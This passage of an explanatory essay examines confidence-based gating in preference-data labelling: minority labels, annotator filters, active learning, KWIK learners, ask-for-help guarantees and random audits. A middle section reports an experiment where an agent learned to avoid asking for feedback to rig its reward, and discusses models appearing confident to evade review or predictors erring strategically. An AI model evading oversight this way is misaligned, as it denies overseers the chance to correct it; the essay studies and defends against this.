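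| Adaptive-DPO | 0.43 | 0.95 |

Adaptive-DPO improves on ordinary DPO by a large margin for SD1.5 and a smaller one for SDXL. Relabelling the data by a majority vote of the original label and four learned scoring models gave SD1.5 a score of 0.32. Adaptive-DPO took about 32 hours to train, compared with 25 for ordinary DPO.

A pilot experiment imitated minority labels by reversing some labels at random. With 20% reversed, ordinary DPO's score on SD1.5 fell from 0.16 to 0.00, while Adaptive-DPO scored 0.34. With 30% reversed, Adaptive-DPO scored 0.31, still higher than ordinary DPO's 0.16 on the original labels.

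These results show that the method handles random errors well, but not what it loses when the labels are sincere. A reversed label records a preference that nobody holds. Random reversals also have no pattern to learn, whereas someone who likes the more catlike girl may make similar choices on many other prompts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues warn that their artificial minority labels differ from real ones. Their tests on the original dataset don't show what the method loses either, because all the scores came from learned models of preference or image quality, which may reflect the majority's taste.

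### What down-weighting costs dissenters

A test with real people's labels comes from *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, whose filter for keeping minority labels came up earlier. The team also tried weighting. For seven countries, they fine-tuned a general reward model on PRISM labels from that country, giving each label the weight

$$W = \min\!\left(e^{(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})/T},\; 1\right)$$

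where the rewards come from the general model and $T$ controls how sharply the weight falls. At $T = 1$, a label for the detailed answer in the 70/30 case would get a weight of 0.43. The table gives average accuracy across the countries, in percent. The last column covers only the test labels that the general model contradicts, on which that model scores zero by definition.

| Fine-tuning on a country's labels | All test labels | Labels the general model contradicts |
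|---|---|---|
| All labels at equal weight | 62.1 | 27.4 |
| Contradicted labels get less weight | 61.1 | 18.2 |
| Contradicted labels get more weight | 56.6 | 46.7 |
| Only contradicted labels, at equal weight | 46.9 | 63.0 |
| Only contradicted labels, with less weight for large contradictions | 62.7 | 40.6 |

Giving contradicted labels less weight lowered overall accuracy by one percentage point, but it lowered accuracy on the contradicted labels by a third. The overall figure barely moved because the model got better at predicting the other labels, the 58.6% that the general model got right. Given that share, accuracy on them must have risen from roughly 87% to over 91%. A developer who checked only the overall figure would have missed the drop on contradicted labels.

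The last row beats ordinary fine-tuning in both columns, so a developer may not have to sacrifice one for the other. With a larger reward model, however, the same combination lowered overall accuracy from 62.9% to 61.4%.

The team doesn't regard low accuracy on contradicted labels as a failure. They argue that the more strongly the general model contradicts a label, the more likely the label is to be a mistake, and that damping extreme preferences guards against learning biased or harmful content. Some of the lost accuracy probably did come from mistaken labels, given how inconsistently some PRISM annotators score the same reply. The team also cautions that a preference isn't an authentic cultural value just because it conflicts with a general reward model.

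### Careless labels, shared products and majority rule

One argument for these gates is that some labels are careless or hostile. *WorldPM* (2025) trained a reward model on forum users' preferences and dropped the labels that conflicted with an existing reward model's scores. This improved results on every benchmark for data from Quora. The gains were smaller for data from StackExchange, which has stricter quality control, and only one benchmark improved notably. Filtering therefore seems to help most where more of the labels are bad.

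Bad labels don't justify deleting all the dissent. If 10% of answers are random, as assumed earlier, about 36 of the 300 dissenting labels are mistakes. Deleting all 300 would also remove 264 real preferences, and would leave about 14 mistakes among the majority labels. It would move the prediction from 0.70 to 1.00, while correcting for the random answers would move it only to 0.72. At the 20% error rate from the retest example, the corrected prediction would be 0.83, so halving the weight of the 300 labels would be about right.

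Filters that rate annotators by how much they agree with each other often remove the wrong people. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three such filters on two datasets with known spammers (annotators who had failed quality checks). One dataset contains 123 people's safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and the other contains 207 crowdworkers' answers to a survey about their work. Spammers made up 15% and 19% of annotators, but the filters were most accurate when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4%. On the survey, no filter ever did better than assuming everyone was genuine. Removing more than about 5% of annotators moved the average label away from the genuine annotators' average.

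Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, which made them less random than genuine annotators. In the 70/30 case, someone who always picks the short answer without reading would agree with most people and pass the filter. A reward model that has learned the majority's taste would also assign those labels high confidence. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using other evidence, such as the time someone spends on each task and test questions with known answers. These checks can catch careless annotators whichever answer they prefer. Hostile annotators may pass them, but a developer can exclude labels that break a written rule without excluding everyone with unusual taste.

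Another defence is that a product that behaves the same way for everyone has to settle on one answer. It does, but developers can record the split before they choose. With all 1,000 labels, they can still ship short answers, have the model ask which kind of answer a user wants, or test an answer that opens with a short summary and continues with the detail. Without the 300 labels, they would see no reason in the data to try the last two options.

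A developer may want only the majority's preference. If 700 of 1,000 labels for one pair favor the short answer, it wins with or without the other 300. But when each pair has only one label, a confidence gate relies on the model's prediction of the majority's choice. If the model confidently predicts "short" for a kind of question on which 700 of 1,000 people want detail, the gate deletes the majority's labels and keeps the minority's. The developer also has to decide which population's majority to use. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends borrowing from survey methods by defining the target population first and then recruiting annotators to fill quotas.

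Majority rule is harder to defend when the question is whether something harms people. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images from 637 people, spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. In simulated safety reviews with five ratings per image, Black, Latino and South Asian reviewers would each probably flag as biased 24 to 28 images that reviewers from outside their group would pass. That is about 6% of the 450 images in the bias category, so the groups would agree on most of them. But if a developer deleted labels that contradict the majority, these warnings would be among the first deleted.

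### Choosing annotators as well as cases

Active learning can gather more evidence about cases on which annotators disagree, but it often treats the disagreement as noise. According to *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025), even methods that allow for unreliable annotators usually assume one true label per case.

Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, also choose who labels each case. They collect one person's label at a time and compare several ways of picking that person:

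- At random.
- By label, picking whoever has most often given the answer that is rarest in the data so far.
- By topic, picking the person whose earlier cases were least like this one.
- By difference, picking the person whose labelling history is least like the other available annotators'.

The main test used DICES, a set of 990 chatbot conversations that 172 people rated as safe, unsafe or unsure, with about 73 ratings per conversation. The table reports F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 100 here. The second column compares the model's answers with the majority label, and the third compares them with each annotator's own labels, averaged over the tenth of annotators whose labels the model predicts worst.

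| Conversations and annotators | F1, majority label | F1, worst-served annotators | Ratings saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random conversations, all annotators | 59.1 | 13.3 | 0.1% |
| Uncertain conversations, all annotators | 46.2 | 11.7 | 0.1% |
| Uncertain conversations, random annotator | 53.2 | 16.7 | 37% |
| Uncertain conversations, annotator by label | 55.5 | 15.5 | 33% |
| Uncertain conversations, annotator by topic | 63.1 | 18.4 | 38% |
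| Uncertain conversations, annotator by difference | 58.9 | 16.9 | 30% |

Choosing annotators by topic gave the best results in both columns. The 13-point gap between the first two rows is weaker evidence against uncertainty sampling than it seems. Both models had used 99.9% of the ratings when the team selected them for testing, so they had learned from almost the same data. Each figure averages only three runs, so unstable training could explain much of the gap. Choosing annotators by topic for random conversations gave 61.0 and 16.4, so differences of two points may also be due to chance.

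A firmer finding is that every method that collected one label at a time worked better for the worst-served annotators than collecting everyone's labels, and used about a third fewer ratings. Choosing annotators at random achieved much of this gain. Seeking out people who give rare labels worked slightly less well for the worst-served annotators than choosing at random.

Seeking out unusual annotators can also exaggerate disagreement. By the end of training, labels from randomly chosen annotators reflected the true level of disagreement on 64% of conversations. Labels from annotators chosen for their differences did so on only 17%, mostly because those labels overstated the disagreement.

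On two other datasets, with only three or four labels per case, choosing annotators helped little. In one, a collection of social media comments, every method scored zero for the worst-served annotators, who always disagreed with the single answer the model gave. Van der Meer and colleagues simulated the process with existing labels, so for each case they could choose only from people who had already labeled it.

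A model can predict each annotator's label separately instead of giving a single answer. *ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) trained a hate speech classifier with one output layer, or head, per annotator on top of a shared language model. The spread of the heads' predictions matched real disagreement much better than an ordinary classifier's uncertainty did, and the model predicted the majority label no less accurately. When the model chose which labels to collect, it reached a majority-label F1 of 52.3 with about 30% of the labels, compared with 55.8 for the full set.

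Separate heads could also help tell a mistake from a minority judgment. Suppose ten people each gave 100 of the 1,000 labels, and three of them consistently chose the detailed answer. Their heads would predict "detailed", so those labels would no longer look doubtful, but an accidental vote for a short answer by one of the three would. This requires knowing who gave each label and having many labels from each person. Wang and Plank note that the same annotators must also remain available, and that it isn't known whether the model's uncertainty would match disagreement in a different group.

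Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, bring the choice of person to preference data. An AI model predicts each person's preferences from a profile, and the developer can afford to replace only some of those predictions with the person's own labels. The estimated value of asking person $i$ about pair $j$ is roughly proportional to

$$s_{ij} \times w_i \times (U_i + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}$$

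where $s_{ij}$ is the expected squared error of the prediction, $w_i$ is any extra priority the developer gives that person, and $U_i$ measures how accurately the current labels represent them, with 1 as the maximum. In this formula, $\rho$ sets how much priority goes to people who are poorly represented. At $\rho = -5$, the same expected improvement counts about four times as much for someone with $U_i = 0.6$ as for someone with $U_i = 0.9$.

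The method estimates $s_{ij}$ from three larger models, so it can identify predictions that are confident but probably wrong. If the first model gives a person a 0.9 probability of preferring the short answer and the larger models average 0.2, the expected squared error is 0.65. A prediction of 0.5 always has an expected squared error of 0.25. An entropy rule would select the 0.5 prediction for human feedback first, whereas this method favours the 0.9 prediction. The method will still miss errors that the larger models share.

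The language models were trained with true labels on 20% of comparisons, with priority given to poorly represented people and a chosen group. The models recovered 75% to 86% of the gap between using only AI labels and using only true ones. The people were simulated personas with synthetic preferences, so the result depends on how well those personas represent real minorities. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) also finds that automatically generated labels help underrepresented groups least. It proposes asking people about the survey questions where the model's answers are least consistent with its other answers.

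### Whether the preferred answer is on offer

Choosing the right annotators doesn't help if they don't want any of the available responses. As with active learning, annotators who prefer detail can't express that preference if every response is short, so the data will contain no dissent for a cleaning filter to remove.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often this happens with people's values. They surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totaling 15,000 people. Participants chose among four responses to everyday requests, such as travel advice. The team had selected three of the responses to represent two opposing values and a balance between them. The analysis used two contrasts from research on world values: traditional versus secular values, and security versus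 self-expression.

People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Their responses matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four separate responses to a request, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time, and security only 30% of the time. Making the models' word choice more random didn't reliably help.

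Prompting one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values" raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. The team then tested whether models could learn each of the four values from different sets of responses, with GPT-4o choosing the response that best fitted the value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary responses did little better than chance against their starting versions, even when the responses came from 21 different models. Those fine-tuned on the more varied responses won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the test shows that varied responses make these preferences learnable, but not that the people who hold them would be satisfied.

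The team used this approach to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five countries. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator made 67 comparisons. Researchers could therefore apply a confidence gate to this dataset and see whose labels it removes. They could also check whether it removes the same people's labels across many prompts, which would suggest a consistent preference rather than repeated mistakes.

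## Whether confidence-based selection weakens human oversight

If a gate entrenches a bias or deletes a minority's labels, people can still repair the damage once they notice it. The charge that gates weaken human oversight is that people become less likely to notice, because the model's confidence decides what reaches them:

1. People correct only the errors they see.
2. The gate decides which cases they see.
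3. The gate doesn't show them cases where the model is confident, including those where it is confidently wrong.
4. The errors most in need of correction may therefore survive.

The third premise follows from how uncertainty-based selection works. Gates that accept confident pseudo-labels have the same effect, and the confidence loss can even counteract a correction that a person has already made. The second premise is weaker, since people also learn about errors from complaints, incidents and separate tests.

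*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives a small example of an error that persists because the agent never tests it. The agent has to find the lowest-cost of three routes through a network, and it learns the cost of a stretch of road only by travelling it. The true cost is 12 for the top route and 13 for the middle one. After one trip along the middle route, an ordinary regression fits the data perfectly and predicts a cost of 13 for that route and 14 for each of the others. The agent then takes the middle route forever, so it never makes the trip that would correct its estimate for the top route.

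### One human answer for 100,000 questions

Paul Christiano, whose 2017 work on learning from preferences came up earlier, posed a precise version of this problem. A powerful algorithm answers 100,000 questions a day by predicting what a human would say. The developer has time to get a real human answer to only one question a day. A day is bad if any of the predictions is unacceptable. The mix of questions stays the same from day to day. The developer wants to choose which question the human answers so that there are as few bad days as possible.

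Christiano measures errors in bits of log loss. The algorithm loses 1 bit if it gave the human's actual answer a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits if the probability was 1/1,024. He assumes that some "good enough" predictor always gives acceptable answers, and that the algorithm's answers are also acceptable on any day when its expected loss, added up over all the questions, is within 1 bit of that predictor's. He also assumes that the algorithm learns efficiently from feedback, meaning that its total loss over any series of answered questions is at most 10 bits more than the good predictor's.

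Suppose the developer picks the question at random. On a bad day, the algorithm's excess loss over all 100,000 questions is at least 1 bit, so a random question reveals at least 1/100,000 of a bit on average. The algorithm can lose only 10 bits in total, which limits the expected number of bad days:

$$\text{bad days} \le \frac{10}{1/100{,}000} = 1{,}000{,}000$$

That is about 2,700 years. The algorithm would improve much sooner if its errors were common, but one error in 100,000 questions is enough to spoil a day and is very hard to find by chance.

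The developer could do far better if the algorithm kept an explicit list of 1,000 hypotheses about how the human answers, one of them correct. Each day, the developer would look for a question on which the hypotheses disagree and ask the human. If each hypothesis predicts definite answers, the reply rules out at least one of them. If the hypotheses agree on every question, they all match the correct one and the day goes well. So there can be at most 999 bad days. Christiano gives a limit of 1,000 bad days for hypotheses that assign probabilities to answers.

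He doesn't think any strategy can do better than about 1,000 in the worst case. For example, there could be 1,024 equally likely hypotheses that agree on everything, except that each has one question that it alone answers differently. A human reply to one of these questions usually rules out only one hypothesis. If the developer tests the correct hypothesis last, the algorithm will have answered that hypothesis's question wrongly every day until then. This uses up exactly the 10-bit allowance, because the algorithm started by giving the correct hypothesis a weight of 1/1,024.

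A neural network outputs a single prediction without such a list. Christiano considers asking the predictor to find questions that it will answer badly. If it succeeds, it learns a lot from the human replies. If it misses a bad answer that exists, it can learn from that too, though perhaps exponentially more slowly.

The obstacle is deciding what counts as a bad answer. When people are evenly divided, even a perfect predictor loses 1 bit per reply, so a high loss doesn't show that a question was worth asking. The developer needs to know how much worse the algorithm did than the good predictor, but doesn't have that predictor. An ensemble can partly replace the list of hypotheses, but its members can share mistakes, and the limit of 999 holds only if one member is correct.

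Christiano also wants a solution that works even if the errors are adversarial, for example if part of the predictor behaves well except in a few strategically chosen situations. Researchers disagree about whether developers need to meet that standard. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that an advanced algorithm trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, including one that Christiano made in 2016. If they are right, developers have less reason to expect errors placed where nobody will look, but models would still make ordinary mistakes with confidence.

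### Learners that ask unless every hypothesis agrees

Li, Littman and Walsh designed the "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework for learners that must recognise the limits of their knowledge. A KWIK learner may respond to any question with "I don't know", and it then receives the correct answer or a noisy observation of it. Any other answer must be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. One larger error makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most $\delta$. The number of "I don't know" responses must also have a limit that holds for any sequence of questions.

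With a finite list of hypotheses and no noise, the learner answers only if all the surviving hypotheses agree. Otherwise it asks, then deletes every hypothesis that gave the wrong answer. It therefore asks at most $|H|-1$ questions for a list of $|H|$ hypotheses, as in Christiano's problem. In one example, one regular at a bar starts fights whenever a particular other regular isn't there to keep the peace. With 10 regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of fighter and peacekeeper, so the learner asks at most 89 times, even though the regulars can form 1,024 groups.

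A KWIK learner can ask for feedback even when its prediction would pass an ordinary confidence gate. If 999 of 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses agree, their combined prediction has 99.9% confidence, enough to pass almost any threshold. The KWIK learner still asks, because the remaining hypothesis could be the correct one, and so it makes no confident errors as long as the correct hypothesis is among those it considers.

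This safety can take an enormous number of questions. Suppose the answer is yes only when certain features are all present, and the learner has to find out which of $n$ features matter. A learner that is allowed to guess makes at most $n+1$ mistakes, while a KWIK learner may have to ask on the order of $2^{n/2}$ questions. For 40 features, that is 41 mistakes compared with about a million questions. Noise also adds to the cost. To estimate the share of people who prefer the short answer in the 70/30 case to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, Li and colleagues' formula gives

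$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.05^2}\ln\frac{2}{0.05} \approx 738$$

answers for that pair alone.

The guarantee also requires one of the learner's hypotheses to be true. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, call this requirement a major limitation and study a version that relaxes it. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* adds that KWIK guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of predictors or a class of linear predictors, and large neural networks are far more complicated than either.

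*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the idea to people who don't always act the same way. Its imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the person it is imitating. Suppose one plausible model of that person gives the short answer a probability of 0.8 and the detailed one 0.2, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator uses the lower figure for each, so it gives the short answer 60% of the time, gives the detailed one 20% of the time and asks the remaining 20% of the time. If both models gave 0.7 and 0.3, it would never ask, and would give each answer as often as the person does. The paper proves an upper limit on how likely the imitator is to cause an event that would have been unlikely with the person in charge, and shows that its questions rapidly become less frequent.

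Arbital warns that active learning, in which a learner chooses its own questions, can lead to "weird" questions that aren't informative. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, a reply to Christiano, considers a worse possibility, that a malicious predictor could disagree about a strange question on purpose so that the system puts it to a person, with harmful results. It proposes asking only about questions that come up naturally and on which predictors with good records disagree. A bad predictor would then have to wait for a suitable question, because it couldn't invent one. For preference data, the equivalent would be to choose from prompts that users sent, rather than letting the model write new ones.

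### Guarantees for systems that ask for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) extends these ideas to agents whose mistakes can't be undone. "Catastrophe" here means any irreparable harm, such as a car crash or a serious medical error. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The paper compares the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe with the mentor's.

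Their general result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor about a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in the next, so it has to guess in every section it hasn't asked about.

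Under stronger assumptions, the agent's extra risk and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero as the number of steps grows. The agent follows the policy it has learned if the current situation is close to one where the mentor chose the same action. Otherwise it asks, however strongly its policy favours that action. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to environments where an action can permanently close off later options, and prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's. Their guarantee depends on several assumptions:

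- A mentor answers whenever the agent asks, and always follows the same policy. The guarantee is relative to that mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor can be careless too.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a class of policies that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn.
- The mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.
- The agent can observe its whole situation and measure similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built.

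In symbols, the similarity assumption is

$$\bigl|\mu(s,\pi(s)) - \mu(s,\pi(s'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $\pi$ is the mentor's policy and $L$ is a constant.

Language models are imperfect judges of their own competence. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best models misjudged theirs in more than one case in five.

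Both methods also ask questions at random. In the 2025 version, the agent asks on a familiar step with probability $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over a million steps, the agent asks on about 3% of familiar steps with one dimension, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction in questions becomes very small in high dimensions and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

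Asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm any one mistake can do, and the random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes in situations that look familiar. A developer who dropped the random questions would lose part of the proof and would no longer test the cases that the oversight argument against confidence gates is about.

### When a model can affect what people teach it

So far, the gate has been a fixed formula applied to a model's scores. A reward model's margin on a pair doesn't depend on what would happen if a person saw that pair, but a more capable model might foresee the consequences. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances when choosing actions. For a language model, this could include knowing which algorithms and data people probably use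 to train it. Such a model could work out that only its hesitant answers go to reviewers, though it might not act on that knowledge.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two ways in which an agent's actions can affect what it learns to value. Their agent learns a reward function while trying to maximise it. After a complete history $h$ of actions and observations, the learning process $\rho$ gives each possible reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$. The process is *uninfluenceable* if there is some rule $\eta$, linking each environment to reward functions, such that

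$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

Here $\mu$ is a possible environment and $\xi$ is the agent's prior belief about which environment it is in. The environment determines the right reward function, and the agent's actions can only provide evidence about the environment.

The process is *unriggable* if the reward function that the agent expects to learn is the same whatever policy $\pi$ it follows. Formally, from every partial history $h_m$, the sum

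$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R$$

must not depend on $\pi$. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the advice of whichever parent the child asks.

| What the child believes | What choosing a parent does | Learning process |
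|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Reveals the same fact either way | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Can change the answer, but not the odds | Influenceable but unriggable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the career | Riggable |

An agent can also rig the learning process by not asking for feedback. In one experiment, a simulated agent on a small grid can ask a parent whether it should be a banker or a doctor. Reaching the money gives a banker a reward of 10, reaching the stethoscope gives a doctor a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.1. Both parents would say "doctor", but until the agent asks, the learning process treats the two careers as equally likely. Heading straight for the money therefore appears to be worth $0.5 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$, while asking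 would leave the agent with less than 1. The agent learned not to ask, and its true reward was −0.1. A second agent, whose reward depended on what the mother would have said if asked, went straight to the stethoscope and received 0.9.

A gate based on a model's confidence could create a similar incentive if the model benefited from avoiding correction and could control how confident it appeared. But the experiment differs from ordinary preference training. Armstrong and colleagues' agent tried to maximise whatever reward function it ended up with, and it learned over many episodes what asking would lead to. Developers usually train a reward model only to predict labels, so training doesn't reward it for changing which labels they collect next. A language model in reinforcement learning is a closer match, because its responses determine which pairs people can compare. But its training usually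 credits a response with its own score, not with its effect on later labels. The experiment shows how an incentive to avoid questions can arise, but not that current models respond to one.

### Scarce attention

Defenders of confidence gates can reply that human oversight could never cover every case. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that providing a human supervisor for every AI system may become impractical as more come into use. They study an agent that can do nothing when a situation looks unfamiliar. Doing nothing is safe, but the agent doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. They prove that if every situation is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss compared with the best policy will approach zero. Caution can therefore prevent some disasters, but it doesn't replace the information that people provide.

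The practical question is then how to use limited human time. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes robots that learn to detect and avoid states they can't recover from, such as having pushed an object off a table. The robots request human help only when they need it, so nobody has to watch them constantly. In preference learning, choosing questions well has measurably reduced the number of labels needed, which also suggests that it can give people more influence per hour.

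Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers a day and reviewers can check 1,000. The model is unsure about 5,000 answers, of which 20% (1,000) are wrong, and confident about the other 95,000, of which 1% (950) are wrong. If reviewers check only uncertain answers, they find about 200 errors a day, compared with about 20 if they check answers at random. Measured by errors found, confidence-based selection makes oversight about ten times as effective, even though reviewers never see the errors in the confident group, which are almost half the total.

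Some errors matter more than others, so finding the most errors is not always best. In this example, checking a confident answer is more useful than checking an uncertain one only if correcting an error in a confident answer is worth more than 20 times as much. That could happen if users act on confident answers without checking them, or if one correction fixes many confident errors that share a cause. If 10% of the confident answers were wrong, the correction would need to be worth only just over twice as much.

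### Who controls the gate

Another reply is that developers set the gate and can lower the threshold, switch to a different measure of confidence or turn the gate off. This is real control, which Christiano's developer also has, but it only helps if the developer finds out that something is wrong. In the example above, the reviewers never see the confident answers, so their results would look the same whether 1% of those answers were wrong (950 errors) or 10% (9,500 errors).

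If developers can change the gate during training, a capable model could also influence those changes. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it is running. Fixing the process in advance would avoid this, but developers would have to specify everything correctly at the start because they couldn't repair a bad gate later. Most developers would reasonably prefer to keep the ability to repair it. They can still reduce the model's influence, for example by taking the confidence scores from a separate model rather than the one whose answers people are checking.

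Whether a particular gate strengthens or weakens oversight therefore depends on facts that its own review data can't fully supply.

| Fact | Favours the gate | Counts against the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate among confident cases | Low, and measured independently | High or unknown |
| Value of correcting a confident error | Similar to that of other errors | Much higher, because users rely on the answer or the error recurs |
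| The model's influence on its scores | None beyond ordinary training | It can appear confident in order to avoid review |
| How people find out about missed errors | From cases that the gate didn't choose | Only from cases that the gate sent them |

Most of the unfamiliar but confident pairs that CoAct checked in one round were wrong, so a developer can't assume the error rate is low. The model's influence on its own confidence scores is harder to measure than the error rate, because a model that had learned to avoid review would produce the same high confidence as one that was right.

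## Random audits, reweighting and records of discarded labels

Developers can find out what a gate misses only if people also label some cases the gate wouldn't have sent them. With enough of these labels, developers can estimate how often the model is confidently wrong and correct some of the distortion in their data.

### How many labels an audit needs

In a random audit, people label cases drawn at random, whatever the model's confidence. A developer who only wants to know about the confident cases can draw from those alone. If the model is wrong on a share $r$ of the cases, the probability that $n$ labeled cases include at least one error is $1-(1-r)^n$. A 95% chance of finding an error requires about $3/r$ labels.

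| Share of cases that are wrong | Labels needed for a 95% chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Audits catch common errors far better than rare ones. Christiano's developer, who gets one human answer a day, would need about 820 years to have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects one question in 100,000.

Common errors are much easier to find. In the earlier example, reviewers checked 1,000 uncertain answers a day and couldn't tell whether 1% or 10% of the 95,000 confident answers were wrong. If they spent 300 of those checks on randomly chosen confident answers, they would find about 3 errors if 1% were wrong and about 30 if 10% were. But they would find about 60 fewer errors a day among the uncertain answers.

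A test can find no errors even when some exist. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts, a test of 313 prompts has a 73% chance of finding no harmful responses. A clean result on 520 prompts shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate of harmful responses is at most 0.57%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) adds that such limits require the sample size to be fixed in advance and the cases to be independent. They may not hold if reviewers decide when to stop based on the results, or if many cases share an author or a prompt.

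A single error may also look like a fluke. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) assumes that auditors will recognise a new type of misbehaviour if it appears at least ten times in the sample. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least ten examples, auditors need about 1,600 labels if the problem affects 1% of cases, and about 16,000 if it affects 0.1%.

Once auditors recognise a pattern, they may be able to find the remaining cases easily. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), an audit of 572 answers found an unexpected group of failures among very long answers. A rule learned from the data flagged 33 answers, and a simple check for answers of exactly 1,024 tokens (word fragments) flagged 32. A length limit had probably cut those answers off.

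Random audits mainly answer the objection that gates weaken oversight, because a model can't avoid a random check by appearing confident. They help less with entrenched bias unless the developer samples each group separately. In the earlier example, only 2.7% of the accepted labels were for group B, so a random sample of 300 would include about eight of them. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives a formula for making several checks at once. To rule out a 1% error rate in each of ten groups, with 95% confidence overall, the developer would need to check 528 labels per group and find no errors. The developer could also use those results to help set a threshold for each group.

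An audit can also reveal hidden disagreement. If a reward model gives its preferred answers an average probability of 0.97, about 9 of 300 audit labels should contradict it. If people split 70/30 on those pairs, about 90 labels will contradict it. One label per pair isn't enough to tell minority judgments from mistakes. No audit will catch errors that the reviewers can't recognise.

### Weighting cases by their chance of selection

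A gate that selects cases for labelling makes the labelled data unrepresentative. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by counting each labelled case $1/q$ times, where $q$ is the probability that it would be selected. A case with $q = 0.9$ counts about 1.1 times, while one with $q = 0.05$ counts 20 times because it stands for itself and 19 similar cases that nobody labelled.

Suppose reviewers check each of the 5,000 uncertain answers with probability 0.9 and each of the 95,000 confident ones with probability 0.05. If 20% of the uncertain answers and 1% of the confident ones are wrong, they will check about 9,250 answers and find about 900 uncertain errors and 47.5 confident ones. The unweighted error rate is about 10%, but the true rate is just under 2%. Weighting recovers the true number of errors on average:

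$$\frac{900}{0.9} + \frac{47.5}{0.05} = 1{,}000 + 950 = 1{,}950$$

If the confident answers had no chance of selection, the total would be 1,000, and no weight could recover the other 950. Every case therefore needs some chance of selection. A simple way to do this is to select a small share of cases at random and let the gate select the rest.

The drawback is a less stable estimate. Each confident error that reviewers happen to find adds 20 to the total, so finding a few more or fewer changes the result a lot. The table compares three ways to allocate the same 9,250 checks. The mixed rule averages the other two rules' probabilities.

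| Selection rule | Probability: uncertain, confident | Standard deviation if 1% of confident answers are wrong (1,950 errors in all) | Standard deviation if 10% are wrong (10,500 errors in all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0.90, 0.05 | 135 | 425 |
| Random | 0.09, 0.09 | 138 | 321 |
| Mixed | 0.50, 0.07 | 116 | 353 |

When few confident answers are wrong, the gate is barely more precise than random selection, and the mixed rule beats both. The gate is clearly the worst of the three when many confident answers are wrong.

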